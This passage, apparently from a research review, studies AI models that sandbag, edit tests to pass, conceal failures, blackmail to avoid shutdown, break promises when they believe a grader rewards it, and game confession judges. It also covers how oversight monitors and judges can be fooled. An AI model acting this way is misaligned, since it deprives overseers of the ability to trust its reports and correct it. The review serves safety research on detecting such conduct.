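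The result was worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The prompt warned that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, which gave the model a reason to answer questions wrongly. After confession training, its reports appeared to reach the top category less often. Barak and colleagues read the missed cases and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the threshold.

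Whether those reports are failures depends on the definition of the misconduct. In them, the model fully admits that it gave wrong answers, but not that it did so in order to be deployed. The motive matters more to a developer, since a wrong answer could also come from an ordinary mistake. The scoring may have contributed to the omission, because the judge does not see the model's private reasoning and can confirm a wrong answer much more easily than a motive.

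OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. It was more likely to confess to deliberate misconduct. A report that lists no failures is therefore better evidence that the model did not knowingly cheat than that its answer is right.

The team also examined missed confessions from before training and found no deliberate omissions there either. If the model wasn't lying in its reports before training, training probably improved them by making them more thorough or precise. It may also have made the model more willing to confess in general. The training judge tended to favor longer reports, which have more room for an apparent admission, and false confessions rose slightly on some tests. But the test judges checked for one specific kind of misconduct and used different instructions from the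 training judge, so the model can't have improved just by learning the training judge's exact standards.

### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues don't assume that their judge is hard to fool. They argue instead that an honest report is easier to write than a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scoring program with a fake solution. Training on the answer then favors cheating. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the confession judge 50% of the time. The model still does better by confessing if the judge can verify an honest report more than 50% of the time. In general, training favors honesty when

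P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

This condition doesn't depend on how hard the original problem is. A model that can't solve the problem can still point to the line of code that fakes the result. The judge then only has to check that claim, which is easier than searching the whole solution for faults. Barak and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest for blatant, intentional misconduct, because the model then has the most evidence to offer. The model writing the report can also draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, which an outside monitor can't see.

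### When a false "nothing went wrong" is just as convincing

Critics object that the condition can fail for subtle misconduct. If a confession claims that nothing went wrong, or admits only a minor fault, the judge may have to check the entire answer to refute it. That can be as hard as judging the answer without a confession, and the developer wanted confessions because judging answers was hard.

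One critic gave the example of a model that tampers with a measurement in a way the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the report as inaccurate. The model would then get full marks 95% of the time if it disclosed the tampering and 99.9% of the time if it didn't. It could also list a few small problems to make its report look complete.

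OpenAI's researchers are exploring heavier penalties for omissions and judges with more computing power. If an accepted report earns 1, a rejected disclosure earns nothing and the judge catches 0.1% of omissions, the penalty for a detected omission must exceed 49 for disclosure to earn more on average than omission. Standard GRPO would weaken such a rare penalty, as it does with random audits. A judge that detected more than 5% of the tampering would restore the incentive to disclose without any penalty.

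A model could also learn to report what the judge would conclude instead of what it knows. Both strategies produce the same report whenever the judge can establish the truth, so training on those cases can't separate them. When the judge is wrong and the model's evidence doesn't change the judge's verdict, the honest report gets less reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related distinction between truthfulness (saying what is true) and honesty (saying what one believes to be true). Rewarding true answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to report its beliefs.

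The OpenAI researchers reply that a model would need to predict the judge very well to benefit from lying selectively. If it is unsure what the judge will notice, telling the truth is safer, and with enough training honesty might become a habit that persists even when a lie would work. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well future models will predict their judges. Developers could also plant shortcuts and reward the model for reporting them, but the model might recognize the planted cases and behave differently elsewhere.

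The word-count experiment supports the argument for honesty, but only in a favorable case. Although the judge could not count reliably, it could recognize a miscounted sentence once the report pointed it out. The out-of-domain tests are also weak evidence against the objection. They gave the model reason to misbehave in its answer but little reason to lie about it afterward, so the absence of deliberate omissions doesn't show that the model would stay honest if it had an incentive to lie. A stronger test would use misconduct that the experimenters know about but the judge has trouble confirming even with the model's help.

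### What agents admit without confession training

Confession training has little to correct in models that already report their failures honestly. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. Experiments from the same autumn show that concealment varies widely between models.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so a correct solution could not pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 65% to 86% of runs by editing the test or writing code to satisfy it. Those three clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of runs. Their reasoning identified it in 95%, so failure to notice the conflict can't explain the low disclosure rate.

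*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions and has a higher estimate. About 51% of final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent had cheated, compared with 83% when it had not. A keyword search had put the first figure at only 18.5% because it missed many disclosures. In *Truthgate* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B hid no failures in 36 runs on impossible tasks, though with so few runs the true rate could be up to about 8%. In nine of those runs, the agent edited the contradictory test and openly said so, though it would have looked deceptive from its actions alone.

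Asking for specific information can reveal much more than ordinary work reports like these. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents 4,799 questions about the state of their work, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. The agents answered 93.6% correctly, while readers who had only the agents' routine reports could answer 52.0%. A confession request is a way of asking for this kind of information, so some of its benefit may need no training. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training.

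Asking an agent to report its failures won't help if it misjudges what its work has established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's startup with a simulated client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. The test didn't justify that assurance. A confession judge who checked only whether the agent had run the test would have missed the error.

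### Smaller replications and related methods

In a small-scale reproduction of the word-count experiment, a researcher trained Qwen3-8B to write five-sentence paragraphs whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model judged the answers. Over 100 training steps, the reports became more honest, but the answers remained poor. The share of answers that met every length requirement went from 5% to 10%, and most answers still gave false word counts.

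The reproduction differs from OpenAI's experiment in two ways that limit what it can confirm. The model did not discover the trick with the brackets, so the researcher's prompt asked it to write a count after each sentence. A word-counting program also scored the reports, rather than a judge that the model could fool. The reproduction therefore shows that a small model can learn to report accurately while it performs badly, but it doesn't test whether honesty is the easiest way to satisfy a weak judge.

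The researcher then pressured the trained model with new instructions. Its honesty held up when it was told that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against its score. When told to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it reported only about 3% of its failures honestly. Requiring models without confession training to number every word before writing the report removed most of their false reports. That fits OpenAI's finding that missed confessions usually come from confusion.

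Other experiments trained models to admit failures without using OpenAI's reward. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains a model on examples in which it makes factual mistakes and then admits them. Researchers later gave models trained this way a hidden harmful goal and questioned them about it. Their answers identified hidden goals with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Training to admit small factual errors therefore carried over to admitting something much more serious.

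In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, training on self-reports in ordinary conversation raised the average honesty rate in five unfamiliar settings from 27% to 52%. Training the model to be honest inside a specially marked block worked no better than improving its honesty in general and then asking it to use the block. OpenAI's method relies on a separate report, but separating the rewards may matter more than the special format.

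In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents on examples of flagging their own covert misconduct as it happened. This cut GPT-4.1's rate of successful, undetected misconduct from 56% to 6%.

Answers and confessions share weights even when they are rewarded separately, so *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a stricter separation. It trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to report honestly. The adapter is switched off while the model writes its main answer, which means that training it can't change the answer.

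### Confessions and production models

Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Confessions can still work when that reasoning is unreadable or absent, and OpenAI found that they remained effective for answers written without reasoning. But a confession is a response to set questions, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. On some tests, a monitor did better when Barak and colleagues gave it confessions, either alongside the reasoning or in place of it. On many others, a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the reasoning, partly because those tests measured the influence of hints and biases instead of rule-breaking.

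The need for a second source of evidence has since grown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. A model with that ability might also be better at leaving things out of a confession. The overview describes monitoring of actions and reasoning but does not mention confessions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used them in training Astra. After the original experiments, the confession researchers had said they wanted more study before deployment, including of the sandbagging result.

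## Experiments that train words and test conduct, or the reverse

Confession training doesn't show whether a model that learns to report its failures will also fail less often. Other researchers have tested this kind of carry-over directly, by training only what a model says and measuring what it does, or the reverse. The words in these experiments include opinions and advice as well as labels. Training words had weak and erratic effects on which actions a model chose in one study, but cut a model's misconduct on a test from 22% to about 1% in another.

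### Paired questions about views and actions

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, a set of 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions. One question in each pair asks for a view, such as whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The other poses the same choice in a specific situation, such as a summer camp counselor deciding between an individual obstacle course and a team challenge. GPT-4 wrote the situations, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%.

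The score is the share of pairs in which the model's two answers match, so random guessing gets 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 76% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 66%. The table shows the other ten models, which are five base models and the same five after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 49% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 65% | 54% |
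| Mistral-7B | 63% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67% | 73% |

All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current ones. Even GPT-4-Turbo's 76% is what a model would get if it applied a firm view to about half of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The "deed" is only a second multiple-choice answer, in which the model picks one of two described actions without performing either. This makes the test closer to a hypothetical survey question than to a record of what the model does. In the 101 pairs on economics, a mismatch may also be a mistake in applying a definition.

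Xu and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes the inconsistency worse, although the match rate rose for three of the five models. They rely on a second measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the options in each question. On this measure, an undecided model looks consistent even when its answers conflict. A model that gives a 55% probability to cooperation in one question and 55% to competition in the other scores 0.99 out of 1. If both probabilities are 95%, the score is 0.29. The drop in scores after instruction training may therefore partly reflect more decisive answers.

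The training experiment is more informative. The researchers trained six models, each with six or seven billion parameters, to reverse their original answers to the questions on opinions and personal values, which have no right answer. They trained either the models' views or their choices of action, and measured both.

The untrained answers changed much less often than the trained ones, and a substantial share of them moved in the wrong direction. If one belief produced both answers, a model that had favored cooperation should choose the obstacle course once training makes it favor competition, whether or not it had chosen it before. In the two models where the researchers checked, views learned in the first rounds of training were more likely to carry over.

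Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's words and actions draw on separate stores of knowledge, but their design allows another explanation. They reversed each model's original answers, so the new answers followed no common principle. A model might have to learn to favor competition for children but cooperation in another setting, and memorizing a new answer letter for each question could be easier than adopting a new outlook.

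Asking models to state the belief behind their choice before making it had little effect on consistency, changing the match rate by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Adding generated situations to the training data helped more. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 86%, compared with 71% when training only repeated the questions. The added data included choices of action, so this gain isn't purely a transfer from what the model says to what it does.

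### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of improving a model's conduct using this scenario and two others, which tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model acts as an agent with tools, so its conduct is a series of simulated actions. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

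To reduce the misconduct, the researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. The misconduct rate fell only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction encouraging the model to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new set it also explained why.

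In another dataset, the model only advised users and took no actions itself. Each user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The advice followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
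| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios, though it contained only about a twenty-eighth as much text. The subject of the advice alone can't explain this, because misconduct fell only to 19% without the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

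Training on advice had a clearer advantage in separate audits, which covered a much wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct. The researchers saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

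Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 had also been trained on scenarios similar to the test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

The advice experiment trained a model on written examples instead of using a label reward, and the advice was about a user's conduct, not the model's own. The experiment therefore shows that training a model's words can change its actions, but not that rewarding a model's statements about itself would do so.

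Training on text that was neither advice nor a demonstration also helped. Kutasov and colleagues used a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs to reduce the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that started from an earlier stage of training. Across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Knowing the document may not have caused the better conduct, since larger training sets could have improved both.

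Good conduct could also depend on small details of the setting. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months after the advice experiment, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The advice result may therefore be better than is typical of such training.

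### Why advice carried over and reversed opinions did not

Similarity between training and test can't by itself explain why training carried over more in one experiment than in the other. In the Words and Deeds experiment, each test situation concerned the same issue as the trained question, but little carried over. The advice data had a large effect even though it was much less similar to its test, with no tools and no dilemma for the model itself.

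The content of the training is a more likely explanation. Training on reversed opinions gave the models new answers without reasons, while the advice repeatedly applied one set of principles. Misconduct differed by a factor of 19 when the advice was rewritten, even though the model and the type of conversation stayed the same, which supports this explanation. The advice also pushed the model toward values that Anthropic had already trained into it, whereas Xu and colleagues pushed models away from their existing answers.

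The source of the training examples may also matter. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why removing examples of bad behavior from training data often fails to remove the behavior. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that blackmailed in the same scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses eliminated the blackmail, but removing the prompts from the training data did not. A model can apparently pick up a tendency from another model's responses even when none of them openly shows it. This might explain why Kutasov and colleagues gained so little from filtered transcripts, which came from a model that sometimes misbehaved.

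Model size could also contribute. The models with reversed opinions had at most seven billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4 is far more capable. A larger model might more easily connect a principle in a conversation with a choice in an agentic task. Neither study varied size while holding the training fixed, so its contribution is unknown.

The two studies also defined success differently. Xu and colleagues looked for a matching change on each issue, while Kutasov and colleagues measured the overall rate of one broad kind of misconduct. Research on people suggests that these measures would give different results, since general attitudes predict patterns of behavior better than they predict specific acts. In Webb and Sheeran's review of research on people, treatments changed behavior by a little over half as much as they changed intentions. That ratio can't be carried over to models, because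 the effect of training a model's words depends heavily on which words a developer trains and how.

### Loan decisions with the real reason left out

The reverse experiment is to reward decisions and check whether the model's explanations change to match. In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct reviewed loan applications that gave details such as age, income, occupation and nationality, then wrote its reasoning and recommended approval or rejection. In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

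Training used GRPO, with up to 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to 0.5 each for proper formatting and a valid answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases.

The model never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, up from 42.8% before training, but usually only when summarizing the application. Instead, it changed how it judged the applicant's finances. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old's yearly expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model treated this as a minor concern when he was Canadian and as a sign of high risk when he was American.

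These explanations still influenced the decisions. The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation from the old reasoning. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so nationality affected the decision mostly by slanting the reasoning. A test that replaced the reasoning would correctly show that the reasoning affected the decision, but a person who read it would be misled about why the model approved the loan. Detecting the bias requires comparing applicants who differ only in nationality.

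GRPO is a plausible explanation for the slant because it reinforces whatever text comes before a successful answer. The model already wrote both favorable and unfavorable arguments about finances, so training could make the favorable ones more common for Canadians. It couldn't reinforce an open appeal to nationality if the model never wrote one. Rewards for stated confidence have the same limitation when a model almost never states a low number.

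Results varied more when the researchers trained the model to base decisions on other attributes, namely gender, age, education, occupation or whether income exceeded expenses. The model learned nearly all of these rules but rarely cited them when explaining its decisions, except for the income rule. After training, the model usually cited an attribute more often if reasoning that used it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and less often if such reasoning had tended to accompany wrong ones. Most of these changes were small compared with the change in its decisions.

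The experiment used one small chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from openly using nationality or gender. The judge model that scored the explanations also had to decide whether an attribute was a real reason or just one detail among several. The rules were simple enough for the model to follow without writing them down. Models that learn complicated ways to cheat on programming tasks often describe them in their reasoning, perhaps because they need to work through the steps. In other experiments, however, penalizing visible reasoning about misconduct removed that reasoning, but some of the misconduct continued.

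### Promises and beliefs about the grader

In all of these experiments, a model might behave well because it accepts the developer's aims or because it expects good behavior to score well. The two motives are hard to tell apart as long as the scoring program, or *grader*, rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

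The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, taught models the grader's preferences by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that presented the preferences as fact. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. The documents described what the grader and others wanted, but not how any model behaved, so a model had no example to imitate.

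Changing only the belief about the grader would be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader prefers one programming style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users want that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of each model. For two opposite styles A and B, one copy learned that the grader wants A and leadership wants B, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

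grader gap = rate of A when the grader wants A − rate of A when the grader wants B

Suppose a model uses style A in 80% of programs when the grader wants A, and in 30% when the grader wants B. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed leadership's preference would have a negative gap.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome an existing preference. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Its average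 gap when choosing between two ways of writing a loop was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

They then used the method to test promises. In one task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its programming task. The promise is an advance label, and using the tool is the conduct. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, for an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

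| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, its odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high in the early version and about 68 times as high in the late version. In one example the researchers selected, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that its work is usually graded on passing tests. It described its own plan as deception, made the promise and broke it.

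The late version broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Most of the gap comes from a sharp fall in that rate when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise much less often after either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The two copies differed in their beliefs about both leadership and the grader, so the gap shows which authority had more influence, not the effect of the belief about the grader alone.

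The pattern was similar in a second task, where a model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. In 14 sets of programming tasks, the late version also sided with the grader on style more than the early version did, while its preferences among the other authorities changed much less. Højmark and colleagues tested several explanations for the increase, including that the late version had simply learned more from the documents, and found none that accounted for it. Still, all the evidence on how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

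*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that a model that keeps promises only because it thinks honesty is being graded can pass a safety test and then behave differently when it believes the grading has changed. The same method could show whether a model trained to give ethical advice would still refuse to blackmail someone if it believed a grader rewarded reaching its goal by any means. A gap near zero would be hard to interpret, though, because models could sometimes repeat what they had learned from the documents when asked directly but failed to use it during a task.

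## Tests for whether a label still tracks conduct

A developer who rewards labels can test whether the labels still track conduct. The first tests need only a log of the model's actions, while later ones require editing its text or internal activity. All of them need a measure of conduct that doesn't use the label.

### Coding conduct with the labels hidden

Suppose the household agent counts as exploring when a command takes it into a room it has not yet entered in the current attempt. A program can check this from the command log without reading any tags. The developer should settle the definition, including awkward cases such as a room the agent has already seen through a doorway, before looking at the results.

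*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) measures exploration from actions alone. It counts how many distinct locations an agent visits, how many it revisits, and how often its information-gathering actions reveal something new. But more exploration is not always better. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), the stronger agents visited fewer distinct states in the puzzle game Sokoban (25 versus 40). That paper also measures the share of visited states that lie on at least one successful route. A developer testing the household agent would want to count clean mugs as well as new rooms.

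Other conduct takes more interpretation. Liu and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that assigns each action of a programming agent to a phase of the plan. Under its rules, creating a test counts as reproducing the bug if the agent has not yet edited the application's code, and as validating the patch if it has. Two of the researchers classified 320 actions without seeing the program's answers, and the agreement among the two people and the program was 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Any rule-based program, including the order check by Oota and colleagues, needs the same kind of check against human coders. Random coding errors weaken any correlation between label and conduct, and a developer could mistake the weaker correlation for decoupling.

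Coders should see neither the labels nor which version of the model produced a run. The developer can remove tags, plans, reasoning and closing reports from the transcripts, then mix runs from before and after training in random order. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that model judges give an agent more credit when it describes its work more favorably, even if its actions are the same.

### Choosing a judge

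If no simple rule captures the conduct, a second model often labels it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested such judges on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program then made copies with one fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

A judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect these faults, because that text was identical in the faulty versions and the fault-free originals. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty versions, depending on the kind of fault, and flagged the originals just as often.

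When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises that the program added to replies, it caught one every time and the other three in only one of 42 cases. A smaller judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also every clean one. The useful figure is therefore a judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its rate on their clean originals.

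*BabelJudge* (2026) lists other weaknesses to test for. A judge may prefer longer runs even when the extra steps don't help. It may miss calls that use nonexistent tools or the wrong arguments. It may also share the tested model's standards for good behavior, a possibility that Contreras's comparison of human and model ratings raised.

Judging whether a plan is good is a different task from judging whether the agent followed it. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, gave these and other questions to separate judges. Together, these judges found 95% of 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general judge found at most 55%. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed fairly well, at 0.77 on average, but agreement for the plan-quality judge was only 0.63 until the researchers refined its instructions. Consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since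 a judge that flags everything is also perfectly consistent.

### A thousand steps before and after

Suppose the developer trains a model with a reward for "explore" tags, then codes 1,000 steps from before the training and 1,000 from after it, all in the same set of houses.

| | Steps | Steps that reach a new room | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, tagged "explore" | 300 | 210 | 70% |
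| Before training, not tagged | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| After training, tagged "explore" | 800 | 344 | 43% |
| After training, not tagged | 200 | 76 | 38% |

After training, the agent uses the tag on 80% of steps, up from 30%, but it still reaches a new room in 420 of 1,000 steps. Before training, new rooms were 40 percentage points more common after the tag than without it. After training, the difference is only 5 points.

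The standard error of a difference between two shares is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps. Before training, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 700), or about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 34 to 46 points. After training, the standard error is about 3.9 points and the interval runs from −3 to 13, which means the tag may no longer carry any information about exploration. The difference fell by 35 points, with an interval from 25 to 45. The overall rate of new rooms is less certain than the matching totals suggest, since a change of up to about 4 points either way would be compatible with these data.

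These calculations treat every step as independent, but steps from the same attempt tend to be alike. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, handled this in their experiments by resampling whole attempts instead of single steps. If each attempt has 20 steps and the correlation between steps in the same attempt is 0.1, the intervals could be up to 70% wider. Even then, the 35-point fall would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

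The average label reward would hide all of this. If each tag adds 0.2 to the reward, the average rises from 0.06 to 0.16 per step, and training seems to be going well. Even if only correct tags are rewarded, the average rises from 0.042 to 0.069, because the agent writes so many more tags that the number of correct ones goes up. A score that also counts an untagged step as correct when it reaches no new room would expose the change, because it falls from 70% to 47%.

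The tag may never have influenced the agent's actions, so the table doesn't show that it has lost its influence. Suppose the agent acts as before and training only adds the tag to 500 steps that used to lack it. If those steps are chosen at random, 150 of them reach a new room, and the difference between tagged and untagged steps falls to 15 points. If only 134 of them do, the results match the "after" rows of the table exactly, and the difference falls from 40 points to 5 without any change in the agent's actions.

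The developer also needs a copy of the agent trained the same way but without the label reward. If that copy reaches new rooms in 50% of steps, the label reward has reduced exploration by 8 percentage points, even though the agent seems unchanged when compared only with its earlier version. Measuring at several points in training also helps. In one training variant in *Learning to Explore*, exploration and task performance both rose and then collapsed.

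### How many runs rare conduct needs

A thousand steps are enough to estimate the rate of something the agent does 42% of the time, but the most important conduct may be rare. If a behavior never occurs in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is about 3.7/n. The step-checking judge that Mohammadi tested had no false alarms in 100 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If only 5% of real runs were faulty, that rate would make nearly half of its flags wrong. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 clean runs without a false alarm. A developer needs about 2,300 runs of each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 1% of runs to 2%.

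Labels for rare conduct are even harder to test, because only runs containing that conduct are informative. If 1% of 1,000 runs contain misconduct, there are only ten cases to test. If the model admits nine of them, its true admission rate could be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%.

A developer who checks only the runs in which the model admits a failure will not find concealed ones. The developer can also review a random sample of the other runs, but the sample has to be large. If the developer samples 100 of 10,000 runs without an admission and finds no misconduct, about 360 of the 10,000 could still contain it. The developer can find more cases by testing the model in situations designed to provoke misconduct, although the model may be more or less honest in them than in ordinary use.

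### Replacing, deleting or fixing the label

To test whether a label influences the action, an experimenter saves the text up to the label, changes only the label, and lets the model continue. The experimenter can replace the label with a different one, delete it, or use the same label in every situation. Because the model's output varies, the experimenter needs to sample many continuations for each version.

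Researchers can test whether the tag caused the original 40-point difference by swapping "explore" for "continue" in the household agent from before training. Repeating the swap with the later agent tests whether training has weakened the tag's effect.

Mouseli and Moayedi ran a test of this kind on reasoning text. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to move log files to an archive without touching any locked file. The researchers created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had each model reason about both histories in a pair, then swapped the reasoning between them.

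With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of 114 pairs. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, which was false for the locked file, it moved the file in 43 pairs, nearly as often as when the file was unlocked (45). With the same swap, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. In a harder version, where the lock had changed since the start, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

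Accurate text sometimes influenced the model less than its own reasoning did. When the researchers placed an accurate table of every file's status just before the command, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 49% without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Editing only the statements about the lock within finished reasoning changed the move in just one pair. A short tag may be more like one of those statements than like the full reasoning. If so, rewarding the tag would not target the more influential text.

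A replacement test measures whether a label influences what the agent does next, not whether the label is true. A true "explore" tag fails if the household agent would have done the same thing after any tag. "Cabinet 3 is empty" passes if the agent writes it without looking and then skips the cabinet because of it, even though the statement may be false.

Deleting a label can hide its influence if the model usually acts the same way without it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave customer-service agents plans that specified which of two records to read first. In retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna read record A first 90.9% of the time with a plan that put A first, 84.9% of the time with no plan, and 0.3% of the time with a plan that put B first. Deleting the A-first plan changed that rate by only 6 points, while switching to the B-first plan changed it by 91.

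The effect of deleting the plan also depended on how the task was presented. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the records in a list. Without a plan, Luna's rate of choosing A fell from 96.7% to zero, so the effect of the same A-first plan rose from 3 percentage points to 100. The researchers supplied these plans, and a model might respond differently to plans it wrote itself.

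Deletion also shortens the text and shifts everything after it. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) recommends comparisons with filler of the same length, a shuffled plan and a paraphrase. In their grid world, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second-ranked move was correct. The model's preference switched every time if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, but only 62.5% of the time if it was already 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence, used as a control, changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. A tag could therefore have less influence if the agent writes it late in its reasoning.

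A good control also checks that irrelevant changes have no effect. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests whether an action changes when a decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes. Changing the household agent's tag from "explore" to "continue" should change what it does, but putting the tag in capital letters should not.

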